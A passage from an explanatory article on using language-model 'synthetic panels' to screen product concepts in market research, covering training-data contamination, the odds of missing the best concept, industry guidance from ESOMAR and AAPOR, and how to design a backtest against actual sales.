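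Synthetic panels make it easier to update the correction when the model changes. A company can't ask last year's human panel to rate last year's concepts afresh, but it can run every old concept through the new model in an afternoon and estimate the correction again. However, the new model's training data may include information about those products. If the data include reviews of a successful shampoo, the model will rate that shampoo's concept highly, and the new correction will look more reliable than it is for a product nobody has reviewed. Companies can avoid some of this problem by running a fixed version of an open-weight model, but they will then be using an older model.

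### Screening many ideas and testing the survivors

The usual compromise is to use a synthetic panel to choose what people test. In Research World, Rocha proposes using one to cut 100 concepts to ten, testing those with real people, and launching the best three. A guide published by the trade site Greenbook accepts synthetic data for screening material before consumers see it, but rules it out for pricing and other high-stakes decisions.

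The plan is appealing because people check every concept the synthetic panel keeps, but nobody checks the 90 it rejects. Wrongly keeping a weak concept costs the company one human survey, while wrongly rejecting a strong one loses it the product, and the company never discovers the mistake.

How often that happens depends on how well synthetic scores predict sales, which no study has measured. An illustrative estimate can combine the correlation of .72 between synthetic and human scores in the Colgate study with the average correlation of .53 between intentions and behaviour. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, synthetic scores would correlate with sales at about .38. With normally distributed scores, the best seller among 100 concepts would then have about a 36 percent chance of ranking in the synthetic top ten. A human survey of all 100 would rank it in the top ten about 52 percent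 of the time, so much of the risk of missing it comes from the say-do gap and would exist with human respondents too.

But few companies could afford to survey people about all 100 concepts. More realistically, managers would pick ten, and if they chose no better than chance, the best seller would be among them only 10 percent of the time. Synthetic screening is worthwhile if it chooses better than the managers do, which a company can check by having them rank the concepts too.

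Under the same assumptions, sending 20 concepts instead of ten to people raises the best seller's chance of being among them from 36 to 55 percent. The ten extra surveys may be cheap compared with losing the best idea.

The company should also test a few randomly chosen rejects with people. Suppose ten of the 90 rejected concepts would have done well enough in such a test to launch. A random sample of five would have a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 would have a 93 percent chance. The 20 could be spread over several rounds of screening. If the rejects that do well have something in common, such as an unfamiliar feature or appeal to older customers, the company will know which kinds of idea to exempt from the screen.

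### What professional bodies ask buyers to check

*20 questions to help buyers of AI-based services* (2025), a checklist from the international market research association ESOMAR, covers which model the supplier uses and whether it belongs to a third party, what data went into the service and where they came from, and what the limitations are. It also covers how the supplier validates the output, identifies biased results and makes sure that the output is fit for purpose.

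These 20 questions are sensible, but a supplier can answer them without giving any numbers. Toluna, which sells surveys and synthetic personas, says in its published answers that it is transparent about its accuracy rates, but the answers don't include those rates. None of the questions covers whether the supplier has compared its forecasts with sales. A buyer should ask about that too, and request the model version and date of each test.

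Formal rules have also begun to cover synthetic respondents. ESOMAR's members must follow the research code it publishes with the International Chamber of Commerce. According to ICC (2025), the latest revision strengthens the requirements to disclose methods, data sources and limitations. The code also now defines responsibilities for synthetic data and synthetic personas, according to a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy. *ISO Insight Standard Updated* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the new version of ISO 20252, which more than 400 research agencies are certified to, includes policies on AI and requirements to monitor it.

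Rothschild and colleagues go furthest on synthetic respondents in their report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Their two chairs work for Microsoft Research and Gallup. They see particularly serious risks to validity when researchers use synthetic answers for anything beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work or exploration, which would rule out most sales forecasts. They want every study to disclose which tasks AI performed, how many human respondents took part, and how people validated the results. They also advise against relying solely on language models to evaluate other language models' work. For a buyer, the number of human respondents may be the most useful disclosure, because a report on "2,000 consumers" could rest on 2,000 people, 100 or none.

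### A backtest with sales as the outcome

Disclosure lets a buyer see what a supplier did, but testing whether the supplier's method works requires comparing its forecasts with sales. Whether the result means anything depends on the details of that comparison.

The products should have been first announced after the model's training ended, and the model must have no access to web search. Verasight took a similar precaution in a test based on a June 2025 opinion poll by including a question about an issue too recent to be in the models' training data. The launches used to estimate the panel's conversion rates should meet the same conditions, or the rates will suit products already covered in the model's training data. Somebody other than the supplier should choose the launches, ideally by taking every one in a category over a set period, because a supplier can always find a few successes.

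The supplier should record its forecasts before it sees any sales and deposit them with a third party, along with the model version, the prompt, the personas and the formula that turns answers into a trial rate. Otherwise it could try twenty prompts and report only the one that happened to fit. Each forecast should include a range, so that the test can also check whether actual results fall within the ranges as often as the supplier claims.

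A human panel should rate the same concepts at the same time as the synthetic panel. The tester can then calculate the replication error and the say-do gap separately for each product. The tester should calibrate both panels with conversion rates from the same earlier launches, since comparing a calibrated panel with an uncalibrated one would only show that calibration works.

The outcome should be the number of first purchases over a fixed period, such as a year, taken from household purchase records of the kind Kim and colleagues used. Both forecasts should use the awareness and availability the product actually achieved. If AuraFoam reached 30 percent of shops when the company had planned on 60, sales would be about half of a forecast based on the plan, however good the survey was.

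The test should also include two cheap benchmarks. One is the average trial rate of earlier launches in the category, which requires no survey. The other is a human survey of about 100 people per concept, roughly what a company would need anyway to correct its synthetic panel.

The number of launches needed to compare the methods depends on how much their accuracy differs. If the synthetic forecast is closer to sales than the human one for three launches in four, about 30 launches give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If it is closer for three in five, it takes about 200. Few companies launch that many products while one model is in use, so several would probably have to pool their results.
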